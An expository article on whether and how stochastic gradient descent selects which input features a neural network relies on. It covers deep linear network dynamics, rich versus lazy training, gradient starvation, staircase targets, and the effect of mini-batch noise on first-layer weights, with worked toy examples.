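# Feature selection by stochastic gradient descent: evidence, theory, and its use for explaining and controlling neural networks

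## What does it mean to say that SGD selects features?

Feature selection by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the tendency of a trained neural network to rely on some usable properties of its input and neglect others, although nobody specified which. SGD and its close variants are the usual way to train neural networks of every size. A network can typically fit its training data in many ways, some of which work better on new data than others. The tendency therefore matters to anyone who wants to know what a trained network does or to influence what the next one learns. Researchers disagree about how general the tendency is and whether SGD causes it.

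### Weights, loss and the update

A neural network is a function f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph and the output a score for "cow". A network may have thousands or billions of weights. It is made up of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer.

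Training starts from random weights and uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, such as the squared difference averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction. In the lecture *Towards Understanding the Implicit Regularization Effect of SGD*, Pierfrancesco Beneventano (2024) compares this to a hiker who reaches a lake by always stepping downhill. Every point on the lake's shore is equally low, and where the hiker arrives depends on where they start and how they walk.

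Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step is expensive, so SGD estimates it from a small random batch of examples:

w ← w − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w)

The sum runs over the b examples in the current batch, ∇ℓᵢ(w) is the gradient of the loss on example i, and η (eta) is the learning rate, which scales the step. If the batch contains every training example, the procedure is full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise. It is therefore the natural control in experiments on the effects of that noise.

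Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a deep learning system into four components: the architecture, the data, the task (the loss) and the learning rule, which includes the random starting point and settings such as the learning rate η. All four are explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training. In their view, the system is hard to understand because the components interact in complicated ways. Features are an example. The update formula contains no term for them, so if training selects features, it does so as a by-product of changing weights.

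### Three things people call a feature

In the simplest sense, a feature is an input variable, such as one pixel or one column of a table. The set of input variables on which a target function depends is called its support. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are blank in every image, so a good classifier doesn't need them. A feature can also be a direction in input space, meaning a weighted combination of input variables, such as the brightness of the upper half of a picture minus that of the lower half. Researchers who look inside networks also use the word for a pattern in the internal activations, such as one that appears whenever the picture contains fur. A result about input variables may not hold for activation patterns, so it matters which sense an experiment used.

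Even in the simpler senses, whether a feature is usable depends on the network as well as on the data. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect of SGD* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) defines the relevant features, for its theorems, as the directions in which the input correlates with the output. The paper also gives an example that this definition misses. If y = x² and the values of x are symmetric around zero, x and y are uncorrelated, although x determines y. A nonlinear network can learn from such an input, but a linear one cannot.

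A network relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the network's output. This is a property of the trained network, and establishing it requires an experiment.

Statisticians, by contrast, select variables deliberately. The lasso, for example, fits a linear model with a loss that includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty drives many coefficients to exactly zero, and the selected variables are those with non-zero coefficients. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) gives a procedure that uses deep networks to select variables while approximately controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant variables among those selected. Such a method gives an analyst a list of variables and an error rate, neither of which ordinary training provides.

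### Why the data leave a choice open

Suppose someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, and in every training photograph the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The animal and the background each predict the label perfectly, so a network can reach zero error by using either one or a mix of both. More photographs of the same kind won't distinguish these networks. That would take a photograph that breaks the pattern, such as one of a cow on sand.

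A toy model shows how training picks one solution when many fit the data equally well. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A linear model receives an animal cue equal to y and a background cue equal to 2y, since the background fills more of the picture. With weights w₁ and w₂, the squared error on every training photograph is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)², so any pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. The gradient always points along the direction (1, 2), so training can move the weights only along that line. Starting from zero, they stop at w₁ = 1/5 and w₂ = 2/5. For a training photograph of a cow, the animal cue then contributes 0.2 to the output and the background cue contributes 0.8. For a cow on sand, the background cue changes sign, so the model outputs 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and classifies the cow as a camel.

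That split follows from the starting point, the scale of the two cues and the fact that gradient steps never leave the line, though no one specified it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the general result that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, when it trains a linear model from zero on an underdetermined least-squares problem, leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. On the same data, the lasso with a very weak penalty would instead have dropped the animal cue and set w₂ = 1/2.

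Such preferences are called implicit bias or implicit regularisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) favours the term "implicit inductive bias" because nobody designed the algorithm to have it. An implicit preference does not guarantee that the solution will work on new data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* warns and the cow on sand shows.

The toy example also shows that the phrase "SGD selects" is ambiguous. Every photograph in it yields the same gradient, so full-batch gradient descent ends in the same place as SGD with any batch size. The selection here comes from gradient steps in general and doesn't depend on randomness. Some authors mean only this when they say that SGD selects features. Others make the much more specific claim that the noise of small batches does something full-batch training cannot.

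Whether the outcome is good is a separate question, which the training data cannot settle. In the 2024 lecture, Beneventano showed a network learning five points arranged in a W. Full-batch gradient descent got stuck at a poor fit, while SGD escaped to a curve through all five. A listener objected that five points are not enough to show that the underlying function is a W. Beneventano agreed and said that the example assumed the simplest process that could have produced the points. Similarly, "use the animal" is the right answer in the cow example because of what people want from the classifier.

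### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim is that some features begin to influence the output earlier in training than others. For example, a network might respond to grass after a hundred steps and to the shape of the animal only after ten thousand. This order alone implies nothing about the end state, because late features can catch up, but it does make it important when training stops.

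A stronger claim, called neglect, is that some features never come to matter for the network's output even though they predict the label and the network could represent them. This can happen once the network can classify every training photograph from the background. As the errors shrink, so do the gradients, and little is left to push the weights towards using the animal. To show neglect, an experimenter has to rule out the possibility that the feature was too weak or too rare to be useful.

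The strongest claim is that SGD reproducibly arrives at one kind of solution even when other solutions fit equally well by construction. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example. A network has to learn to return its input unchanged, from examples whose labels contain random noise. In the one-dimensional version, it multiplies the input by two adjustable numbers, a and c, so every pair with ac = 1 is equally good, such as 1 and 1 or 10 and 1/10. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the average loss would stop at the first such pair it reached. SGD quickly reaches the curve formed by these pairs, then keeps drifting along it until it settles at a = c = 1 or a = c = −1, depending on the start.

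SGD settles at these two points because the gradients on individual examples are typically smallest there. These gradients average to zero everywhere on the curve, but their typical size varies. With input x and label noise ε, both of variance one, the gradient on one example is −2εcx for a and −2εax for c, so its expected squared length is 4(a² + c²), which is smallest on the curve at those two points. In larger networks of the same type, the preferred solution changes with the shape of the label noise. It also changes when each weight matrix is written as a product of two matrices. The network can still compute the same functions, but its weights collapse to zero.

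Arditi and colleagues do not prove that SGD must converge to the solutions they predict, but their trained networks match the predictions closely. The result tells us only a limited amount about feature selection, because the competing solutions all compute the same function and differ only in their internal arrangement. A network that relies on the animal computes a different function from one that relies on the background, even if the two agree on the training set, so a preference between them needs separate evidence.

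### What would make it a principle

Many real regularities in deep learning are not principles. For feature selection by SGD to count as one, it should, first of all, hold across architectures and tasks. Simon and colleagues set out seven requirements for a theory of deep learning, including that it be explicit about where it stops applying. They expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. Much of the clearest evidence on feature selection, however, comes from such cases, especially linear networks, and it is still unclear how far these results extend to the networks people use.

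A claim that SGD selects certain features should also let someone look at the data and training set-up, predict which features the network will learn, and then train it to check the prediction. "Networks learn the simplest features that work" can't be tested this way if the only measure of simplicity is what networks turn out to learn.

The selection must also be due to training itself. This is the hardest condition to check, since the data, the architecture and the loss are always present too. Checking it requires changing the learning rule while holding the rest fixed. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, did this with a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, varying the size of the random initial weights. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, every version fitted more than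 99.5% of the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap essentially unchanged.

Solutions that fit equally well can be very different, and the learning rule affects which one training reaches. With Adam, a variant that adapts the step for each weight, the gap was only 4.3 points. But SGD with a high learning rate, momentum, a penalty on large weights and artificially varied images closed the gap, at 94.2% accuracy. Das and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the whole training recipe rather than on the optimiser alone. Their experiment measures accuracy and does not identify the features behind it. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any claim that "SGD prefers X" if it leaves out the learning rate, the batch size and the starting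 point.

### Who proposes what

Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) make the most direct claim that SGD selects input features. They report that SGD with small batches shrinks the first-layer weights attached to irrelevant inputs, whereas full-batch gradient descent without an explicit penalty generally leaves many of these weights in place. They connect this to interpretability, because a person can read off part of what the network uses if the first layer shows which inputs matter. On MNIST, they find that smaller batches make the relevant region of the image stand out more clearly. Their proofs cover linear networks, and several apply only to diagonal linear networks. Their evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental.

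They present the finding as an effect of implicit regularisation and do not call it a principle, nor does Beneventano elsewhere. Beneventano's home page summarises the result in two sentences, and the 2024 lecture gives a fuller account that includes its limits. A penalty on large weights selects features better than small batches do, and Beneventano was unsure how much of the theory holds when a training set is so large that the network trains on each example only once or twice. Mikhail Belkin's group has proposed another mechanism for how networks come to ignore what they do not need, which Belkin says in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn?* explains "at least some" of this selective attention.

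The word "principle" comes from Tomaso Poggio, the senior author of the 2024 paper, who uses it for other ideas. Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) name two in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*. One is sparse compositionality, which holds that the functions worth learning are built from a small number of reusable parts, each with only a few inputs. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Position* that a theory of deep learning must include it, and Poggio (2026) derives it in *A Perspective* from the requirement that a computer be able to evaluate the function efficiently.

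Genericity, the other principle, holds that such functions do not depend on a special choice of the zero point of their inputs. For example, the product x₁x₂ has no part that depends on x₁ or x₂ alone, but moving both zero points by one turns it into (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) = x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ + 1, which has two. Poggio and Gabrieli explain SGD's reliability by arguing that these simple parts give the gradient something to follow from the start. They call genericity a conjecture and the less established of the two principles. Poggio (2026) goes further in the prologue to the draft *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, calling both principles "logical inevitabilities", although a later chapter is still titled "More on Genericity Conjecture". The draft's chapter on the principles of deep learning lists only these two, both of which describe the functions to be learned, and a separate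 chapter covers implicit regularisation.

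## Why does gradient descent learn some features before others?

In the cow and camel example, full-batch gradient descent and SGD reached the same solution, so sampling noise did not contribute to the model's reliance on the background. Training can favour a feature without sampling noise in several other ways. The simplest occur in linear networks, whose layers compute weighted sums with no nonlinear function, when the steps are so small that the noise of individual batches averages out.

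### Growth that feeds on itself

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, found formulas for how deep linear networks learn. Adding a second layer to a one-layer linear network changes only the path that training takes, not what the network can represent, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

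Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, and let a feature be a direction in input space. Write σ for the strength of the association between the feature and the output in the training data, and s for how strongly the network's output currently responds to the feature. The squared error is smallest when s = σ. In a one-layer network s is a single weight, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps gives

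ds/dt = σ − s

where time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The gap between s and σ shrinks at the same relative rate whatever σ is. Starting near zero, a strong feature and a weak one both cover half the distance to their final values in about 0.7 units of time.

In a two-layer network s is the product of two weights, u in the first layer and v in the second. The gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor, so du/dt = v(σ − s) and dv/dt = u(σ − s). If u and v start out equal they stay equal, and the product rule gives

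ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

The speed of growth now depends on s itself. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so s barely changes while both are tiny. It grows exponentially, at a rate of 2σ, until it approaches σ and levels off.

If one feature has σ = 1, another has σ = 0.25, and both start at s = 0.001, the strong feature is half learned at time 3.5, when the weak one has reached only about 2% of its final value. The weak feature is half learned at time 11. Stopping training at time 5 gives a network with 96% of the strong feature and 5% of the weak one, while training until time 20 gives nearly all of both. So the equation explains why the network learns the strong feature first, but it explains why a network neglects the weak feature only if training stops early.

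In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the same three researchers applied these formulas to a network that learns the properties of living things such as canaries, salmon, oaks and roses. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the distinction between birds and fish, so it has a larger σ and the network learns it first. Until the network learns to tell birds from fish, it treats a salmon much like a canary, so its prediction that a salmon can fly rises for a while before falling, although no training example showed a flying salmon. Saxe and colleagues prove that a one-layer network never makes this kind of temporary mistake.

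A feature unrelated to the output has σ = 0, and the two-layer equation becomes ds/dt = −2s². Starting from 0.001, s takes 500 units of time to halve. Small useless weights therefore shrink very slowly, which is consistent with the finding by Beneventano and colleagues that full-batch gradient descent leaves many irrelevant weights in place.

### What small initial weights do

The weak feature lags further behind the strong one when both start smaller. If both start at s = 0.1, the weak feature has grown from 40% to 54% of its final value by the time the strong one is half learned. If both start at one millionth, it has reached about 0.01% by then. Smaller weights have to grow by a larger factor, so the difference in growth rates compounds for longer.

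This is one side of a broader division between rich and lazy training. Training is lazy when the initial weights are large, because a small relative change in each weight is then enough to fit the data. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights stays nearly constant, so the network behaves like a linear model on features fixed by its random initialization. *An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Kunin, 2025) illustrates the difference with a wide two-layer "student" network that learns to imitate a narrow "teacher". When the student's initial weights are large, it fits the data quickly and its neurons barely move. When they are small, training is rich: the student's neurons turn towards the teacher's, and the loss goes through long plateaus.

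A lazy network also learns some things before others, because it learns fastest in the directions to which its initial features respond most strongly. Training doesn't change those features, which seems to hurt performance. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach report, in an abstract that Kunin reproduces, that common image classifiers perform worse when trained lazily.

Initial weights can also change where training ends. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out for a diagonal linear network, in which every input variable has its own separate route to the output. The coefficient of input i is the difference of two squared weights, βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ², and every weight starts at the same value α, so that all coefficients start at zero. During training, each input accumulates a push hᵢ, a sum of its values over the training examples,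 weighted by the errors. In a one-layer model that starts from zero, the final coefficient is simply hᵢ. In the diagonal network it follows from their theorem that

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(hᵢ)

The function sinh is almost linear near zero and almost exponential further out. If α is large, small pushes are enough to fit the data, so the coefficients are nearly proportional to the pushes, and training ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as it does with one layer. If α is small, fitting the data takes large pushes, and the exponential makes a coefficient with a modestly larger push far larger than the others. As α approaches zero, training ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which is typically sparse. The lasso with a very weak penalty gives the same solution, but here the training loss includes no penalty.

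In the cow example, the background cue is twice as large as the animal cue, so the gradient on its coefficient is also twice as large. With α = 1, the coefficients end at about 0.20 for the animal and 0.40 for the background, nearly the same as in the one-layer model. With α = 0.03, they end at about 0.02 and 0.49. This reduction in α moves the output for a cow on sand from −0.6 to −0.96, so the model misclassifies it with more confidence.

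When only a few input variables matter, a sparse solution needs far fewer training examples to work on new data. Woodworth and colleagues show that if r of d variables matter, the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values needs a number of examples proportional to r log d, while the one with the smallest sum of squares needs a number proportional to d. With five relevant variables out of 1,000, that is a few dozen examples compared with about a thousand, up to constant factors. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so training error can't be used to tell which one will work better on new data.

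It is less clear how close real networks come to the rich extreme. With two layers, α may have to be exponentially small before the solution is nearly the sparse one, and training from such a start is very slow because the gradient vanishes when all weights are zero. With three or more layers, a moderately small α is enough. Widening a network, like increasing its initial weights, moves it away from the rich extreme. In experiments with deep nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initial weights put these networks at the edge of the lazy regime.

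The relative size of the layers' initial weights matters as well as their overall size. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that a diagonal network with small initial weights can still train lazily if one layer starts much larger than the other. The two-layer equation makes this plausible. If u is large and v is tiny, v changes much more than u, and the product behaves like a single weight. The length of training matters too, at least for classifiers. Their usual loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), sufficiently long training produces the rich solution from any starting size, though this may take far longer than anyone trains.

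### Gradient starvation

In Saxe and colleagues' equations, each feature has its own σ and learns at a speed that doesn't depend on the other features. This independence assumes uncorrelated inputs and squared error, but most classifiers use cross-entropy loss instead. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, let m be an example's label multiplied by the network's output, so that m is large when the network is confidently right. The loss on the example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to about 0.007 at m = 5.

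The same factor multiplies the gradient for every feature in the example. Once a network has used the grass to reach m = 5 on a photograph, that photograph contributes about 75 times less to learning the cow's shape than it did at the start. The shape is as informative as before, but little error remains on that photograph to drive learning.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It considers a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction also has a second. Both features are perfectly reliable signs of the class, yet the trained network isn't confident about an example that has only the rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea from a feature's frequency to its strength. By their definition, feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 in the data lowers the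 network's final response to feature 2.

They prove that starvation happens in a lazy network trained using cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, when there are two classes and two features that overlap slightly in the examples, and feature 1 is the stronger. So starvation doesn't need the compounding growth of small weights, because the loss alone is enough to couple the features. However, a "feature" in this theorem is a direction in the space of the network's initial gradients, which need not correspond to anything like grass or colour. We need experiments to find out whether the theorem describes features like those.

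In the clearest experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two crescents of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs did. This penalty keeps m from growing large, so the examples keep contributing gradient. Its success is good evidence for the proposed cause, which implies that such a penalty should work.

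Their image experiments show larger effects but are harder to interpret. In one, a network classified digits as 0–4 or 5–9. The images were coloured so that colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 91% accuracy on the training images and 24% on the test images. The output penalty raised test accuracy to 68%, compared with 73% for a network given the images in grey. The penalised network had learned the shapes but still used colour. When tested on coloured squares without digits, it and the ordinary network were each right only 9% of the time.

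But a quarter of the labels in this experiment were deliberately wrong, which limited shape to 75% accuracy and made colour the better predictor during training. It was therefore reasonable for the network to learn colour from the training data. The researchers also tuned every method on the test environment. On photographs of celebrities, ordinary training classified hair colour with 95% accuracy overall but only 40% for blond men, the worst group. The penalty raised accuracy for blond men to 83%. They made up less than 1% of the training photographs, so their rarity may partly explain the low accuracy under ordinary training.

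Starvation can delay the learning of a feature or permanently limit it. Under plain cross-entropy, the gradient never quite reaches zero, so a starved feature may keep growing, but more and more slowly. With a penalty on the weights, training has a definite end point, and according to the theorem, a stronger competing feature lowers the weak feature's share at that point.

Neurons can starve one another in much the same way, even with squared error. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks with full-batch gradients, a penalty on large weights and artificial random noise. The label was the product of a few of the inputs, each of which was +1 or −1. All neurons face the same remaining error, but those that happen to start better aligned with the relevant inputs receive larger gradients. As these neurons grow, they reduce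 the shared error, and the penalty pulls the other neurons back towards zero. No neuron specialised with 100 training examples, but with 1,000 a few specialised strongly while most stayed close to where they began. A simpler theory that treats all neurons as statistically alike predicted roughly when learning would begin, but badly underestimated how much the network would improve afterwards. Göring and colleagues closed most of that gap by letting the theory assign each input its own adjustable importance.

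### When simple features lead to complex ones

Learning one feature can also speed up the learning of another. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is the product x₁x₂x₃. Knowing one or two of these inputs gives no information about the product. When the weights are near zero, the gradient therefore gives almost no indication of which inputs matter.

Now suppose the target adds two terms to that product, giving x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Because x₁ by itself correlates with this target, the weights on x₁ start to grow at once. A neuron that responds to x₁ generally has a different slope when x₁ = +1 than when x₁ = −1, so the gradient for its weight on x₂ now includes the average product of the target and x₁x₂. This average is 1 because the target contains the term x₁x₂. The weight on x₂ grows, the neuron comes to respond to x₁ and x₂ jointly, and the weight on x₃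 then grows in the same way.

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues call such targets staircases. *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (Telgarsky, 2022) notes that their training procedure can learn staircases but not the bare product. In later work, Abbe and colleagues define a target's leap as the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds when the terms are added in the best possible order. The staircase above has leap 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3. They conjecture that training time grows roughly like d² for leaps of 1 or 2 and like d to the power of the leap for larger leaps, where d is the total number of inputs. With 100 inputs, going from leap 2 to leap 3 would make training take about a hundred times as long.

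How easily a network learns a complex feature depends on what else the target contains. The same idea underlies Poggio and Gabrieli's genericity conjecture, since shifting the zero points of a product's variables adds lower-degree terms that can help a network learn the product. If most real targets contain such terms, products without them are a poor guide to which targets are hard to learn.

Rich training has a theoretical advantage even when the target is just the product of two inputs. To learn x₁x₂ from d inputs with error ε, any method with fixed features needs a number of examples proportional to d²/ε, while a network that adapts its features can learn it with about d/ε. Telgarsky proves that ordinary SGD with one example per step achieves the d²/ε rate. The proof for d/ε uses an idealised gradient descent in which the weight vectors of first-layer neurons can change length but not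 direction, and it requires a network with about dᵈ neurons.

In a network that wide, some neurons point in useful directions from the start, and training only has to make them larger, so it is literally selecting features that already exist. In small experiments with 20 inputs, Telgarsky found that neurons rotated less in a network with 256 of them than in one with 16, and their sizes ended up more unequal.

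### A linear teacher and infinitely many exact fits

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, brought several of these mechanisms together in one proof. The target, or teacher, is linear: y = βθ·x, where θ is a direction of length one, β sets the scale and the inputs x are Gaussian. The student is a two-layer network of m neurons,

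f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. SGD trains both layers at once, on one example at a time from a fixed training set, with no penalty. Least squares would find the teacher immediately. The question is how the network will arrange its neurons to represent it.

A network with two neurons can fit the teacher exactly only if one neuron points along θ and the other along −θ, which works because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. With four or more neurons, there are infinitely many exact fits. If the teacher is y = x₁, for example, one pair of neurons can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + x₂, and a second pair can compute x₁ − x₂ in the same way. Half the sum of the two is exactly x₁, although all four neurons point 45° away from the teacher's line. In other exact fits, the neurons can be at any angle to this line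 between 0° and 90°.

Each of these fits is right on every possible input, so every gradient is zero and SGD started at any of them would stay there. By contrast, in the networks of Arditi and colleagues, label noise kept pushing the weights along the curve of good solutions. Any preference SGD has among the fits here must therefore come from the path it takes to reach one.

Tsikouras and colleagues prove that, from sufficiently small initial weights, SGD brings every neuron close to θ or −θ and then fits the teacher to any desired accuracy. In the first phase, alignment, the network's output is close to zero, so the error is approximately the teacher's output. Each neuron is active on half of the input space, and because Gaussian inputs are symmetric, the average update over any such half is along θ. Whether the update moves the neuron towards θ or −θ depends on the sign of its output weight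 aⱼ, not on its starting angle.

Let A be |aⱼ|, the size of the output weight, and B the part of wⱼ that points towards the chosen end. On average, each step increases A by a small fixed fraction of B, and B by the same fraction of A. Their sum therefore grows exponentially while their difference shrinks towards zero, and the part of wⱼ at right angles to θ stays about the same. Suppose a neuron starts at right angles to θ, with A and the length of wⱼ both equal to 0.01. By the time the sum has grown twentyfold, A and B are both about 0.1, and the neuron points less than 6° away from θ.

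In the second phase, growth, the neurons become large enough to fit the teacher. If P is the combined strength of the neurons on one side, its growth per step is approximately proportional to P(β − P), which has the same form as Saxe and colleagues' two-layer equation. The hard part of the proof is showing that the neurons don't turn away again as they grow. Neurons on the same side stabilise one another, and neurons on opposite sides are almost never active on the same input, so they interfere very little.

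The starting weights also determine how much each neuron contributes. A neuron's final share of its side's total is proportional to the square of its initial A + B. If two neurons on the same side start with weights of equal size, one at right angles to θ and the other at 60° to it, they end up with about 31% and 69% of the total. Neither the data nor the loss favours this split over any other.

Experiments support this account. In one run with two inputs and 1,000 neurons, every neuron stayed within about 3° of its final direction from step 4,340 on, but the loss didn't fall below one millionth until step 6,440. In 60 runs with 20 inputs and 4, 16 or 64 neurons, the neurons always aligned before the network fit the data, and the predicted shares closely matched the observed ones.

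The result depended on small initial weights. In a sweep over the initial scale, every run fitted the teacher within 30,000 steps at scales up to 0.03, and none did at 0.1 or above. At a scale of 1, the worst-aligned neuron was typically still 44° out of alignment at the end of training. Networks with Xavier initialisation, a common scheme, also failed to fit the teacher or align within 15,000 steps. These runs might have succeeded with more training, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

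When the inputs varied more in some directions than others, the early pull leaned away from θ towards the directions with more variance. When the teacher lay between a high-variance and a low-variance direction, neurons first turned towards the high-variance direction and only later towards the teacher. When the teacher lay along the direction of least variance, and the most variable direction had ten times as much variance, no run fitted the data within 40,000 steps. Early in training, then, the network follows whatever has the largest unnormalized correlation with the target, such as the oversized background cue in the cow example.

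Although the paper's title names SGD, the proof doesn't treat sampling noise as a cause. It groups the steps into blocks long enough for the noise to average out and shows that each block stays close to a full gradient step. In the experiments, a smaller learning rate also made the predicted shares more accurate, as one would expect if noise only adds random variation to the outcome. Tsikouras and colleagues cite a related proof by Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi of alignment and fitting with two neurons under ordinary gradient descent.

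The guarantee holds only up to a finite fitting time, and long training on noisy labels can undo the alignment. More importantly for feature selection, every exact fit computes the same function and responds to the same single direction in the input. Measurements of how the output responds to the input, such as the average gradient outer product (AGOP), therefore can't distinguish the aligned network from other exact fits. The theorem predicts how a network will represent the one feature it needs, but the teacher has no second feature, such as a background, that the network could have used instead.

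## What does the randomness of mini-batches add?

The mechanisms in the previous section all work without sampling noise. In SGD, the gradient of each random batch equals the full gradient plus an error. These errors average to zero over all possible batches, but they can still favour one solution over another when their size depends on the weights. For example, if one step raises a weight by 10% and the next lowers it by 10%, the weight ends up 1% smaller, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

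### One irrelevant input

Beneventano and colleagues give a small example of this effect. A network with one input x, a first-layer weight u and a second-layer weight v outputs uvx. The training set contains two examples, both with x = 1, labeled +1 and −1. The input therefore carries no information about the label, and the squared error is smallest when the output is 0, which happens when u, v or both are zero.

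Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the output, averaged over the batch. If the loss is half the squared error, then g = uv − y for a single example with label y. The gradient is gv for u and gu for v, so one step of training is

u ← u − ηgv

v ← v − ηgu

If we square both new weights and subtract, the terms containing uv cancel, which leaves

u² − v² ← (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²)

As long as the steps are not too large, every step with a non-zero g brings u² and v² closer together. This effect depends on g only through its square, so errors that average to zero still have a lasting effect.

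In full-batch training, the two labels cancel and g = uv. Suppose u starts at 2 and v at 0.5, with η = 0.1. After about 20 steps, v is practically zero and u has stopped at 1.92. The gradient is then practically zero too, so further training barely changes u or v.

With one example per step, g stays close to +1 or −1 even when uv = 0, because no output fits both labels. Each step therefore multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by about 0.99, leaving less than 1% of it after 500 steps. The average gradient also pulls uv towards zero. When u² and v² are nearly equal and uv is near zero, both weights must be small, so SGD moves u and v towards zero together, with some fluctuation.

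Larger batches weaken the effect. Averaging over b independently drawn examples divides the average of g² by b, so the imbalance shrinks by a fraction of about η²/b per step. With batches of ten, about 61% of the imbalance would remain after 500 steps. The speed of ordinary learning is proportional to η, so the strength of the noise effect relative to ordinary learning is proportional to η/b.

The example also works only because its labels contradict each other. If both labels were 0, every example's gradient would be zero once uv reached zero, and SGD would stop with a large u, just as full-batch training does.

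Both solutions output 0 for every x. In the full-batch solution, only the second layer blocks the input, while in the SGD solution the first layer doesn't use it either. Someone who inspects only the first layer can see that the SGD network doesn't use the input, but would wrongly conclude that the full-batch network does.

### Finding the support in the first layer

The main results of Beneventano and colleagues concern networks with many inputs. Here the support consists of the relevant directions, meaning those in which the input correlates with the output. They assume that in the training data, the relevant directions are uncorrelated with the irrelevant ones.

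Their first theorem covers fully connected linear networks of any depth, trained on squared error. On average, one training step multiplies a first-layer weight on an irrelevant direction by

1 − ηam for full-batch gradient descent

1 − ηam − η²a²c²/(2b) for SGD

Here m is the mean squared input along that direction, and a measures how strongly the later layers respond to the neuron. c depends on the fourth moment of the input, which is larger when a few examples have unusually large values. Both procedures shrink the weight, and SGD shrinks it faster by an amount that grows with η/b.

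The extra term doesn't require noisy labels, only batches with different inputs. Suppose one example has x = 1, another has x = 3, and both have the label 0. If ηv² = 0.05 and v barely changes, one pass of SGD through the two examples multiplies u by 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.5225. Two full-batch steps multiply it by 0.75² = 0.5625. In general, if batches make the shrinkage vary by δ on either side of its average α, then

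(1 − α + δ)(1 − α − δ) = (1 − α)² − δ²

which is less than (1 − α)². The published version of this equation has a sign error, with +δ in both factors.

The weight can shrink faster and still not reach zero, because a appears in both terms. If the later layers stop responding to the neuron first, a becomes zero and the first-layer weight freezes, as u did at 1.92. Beneventano and colleagues prove that this is the usual outcome of full-batch training in diagonal networks, where each input has its own chain of weights. The network learns to ignore an irrelevant input by shrinking whichever weight in its chain started out smallest, which is often not the first-layer weight. In a network with three layers and ten irrelevant inputs, the probability that all ten first-layer weights vanish is less than 1 in 59,000.

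SGD avoids this outcome if something keeps the gradients fluctuating, such as noisy labels or a pattern the network can't represent. Training then has two phases. The first lasts for a number of steps proportional to 1/η. During it, the network learns the target, and SGD behaves much like full-batch training. In the second phase, which a stable full-batch run doesn't have, SGD moves among solutions that fit about equally well, and the irrelevant first-layer weights shrink.

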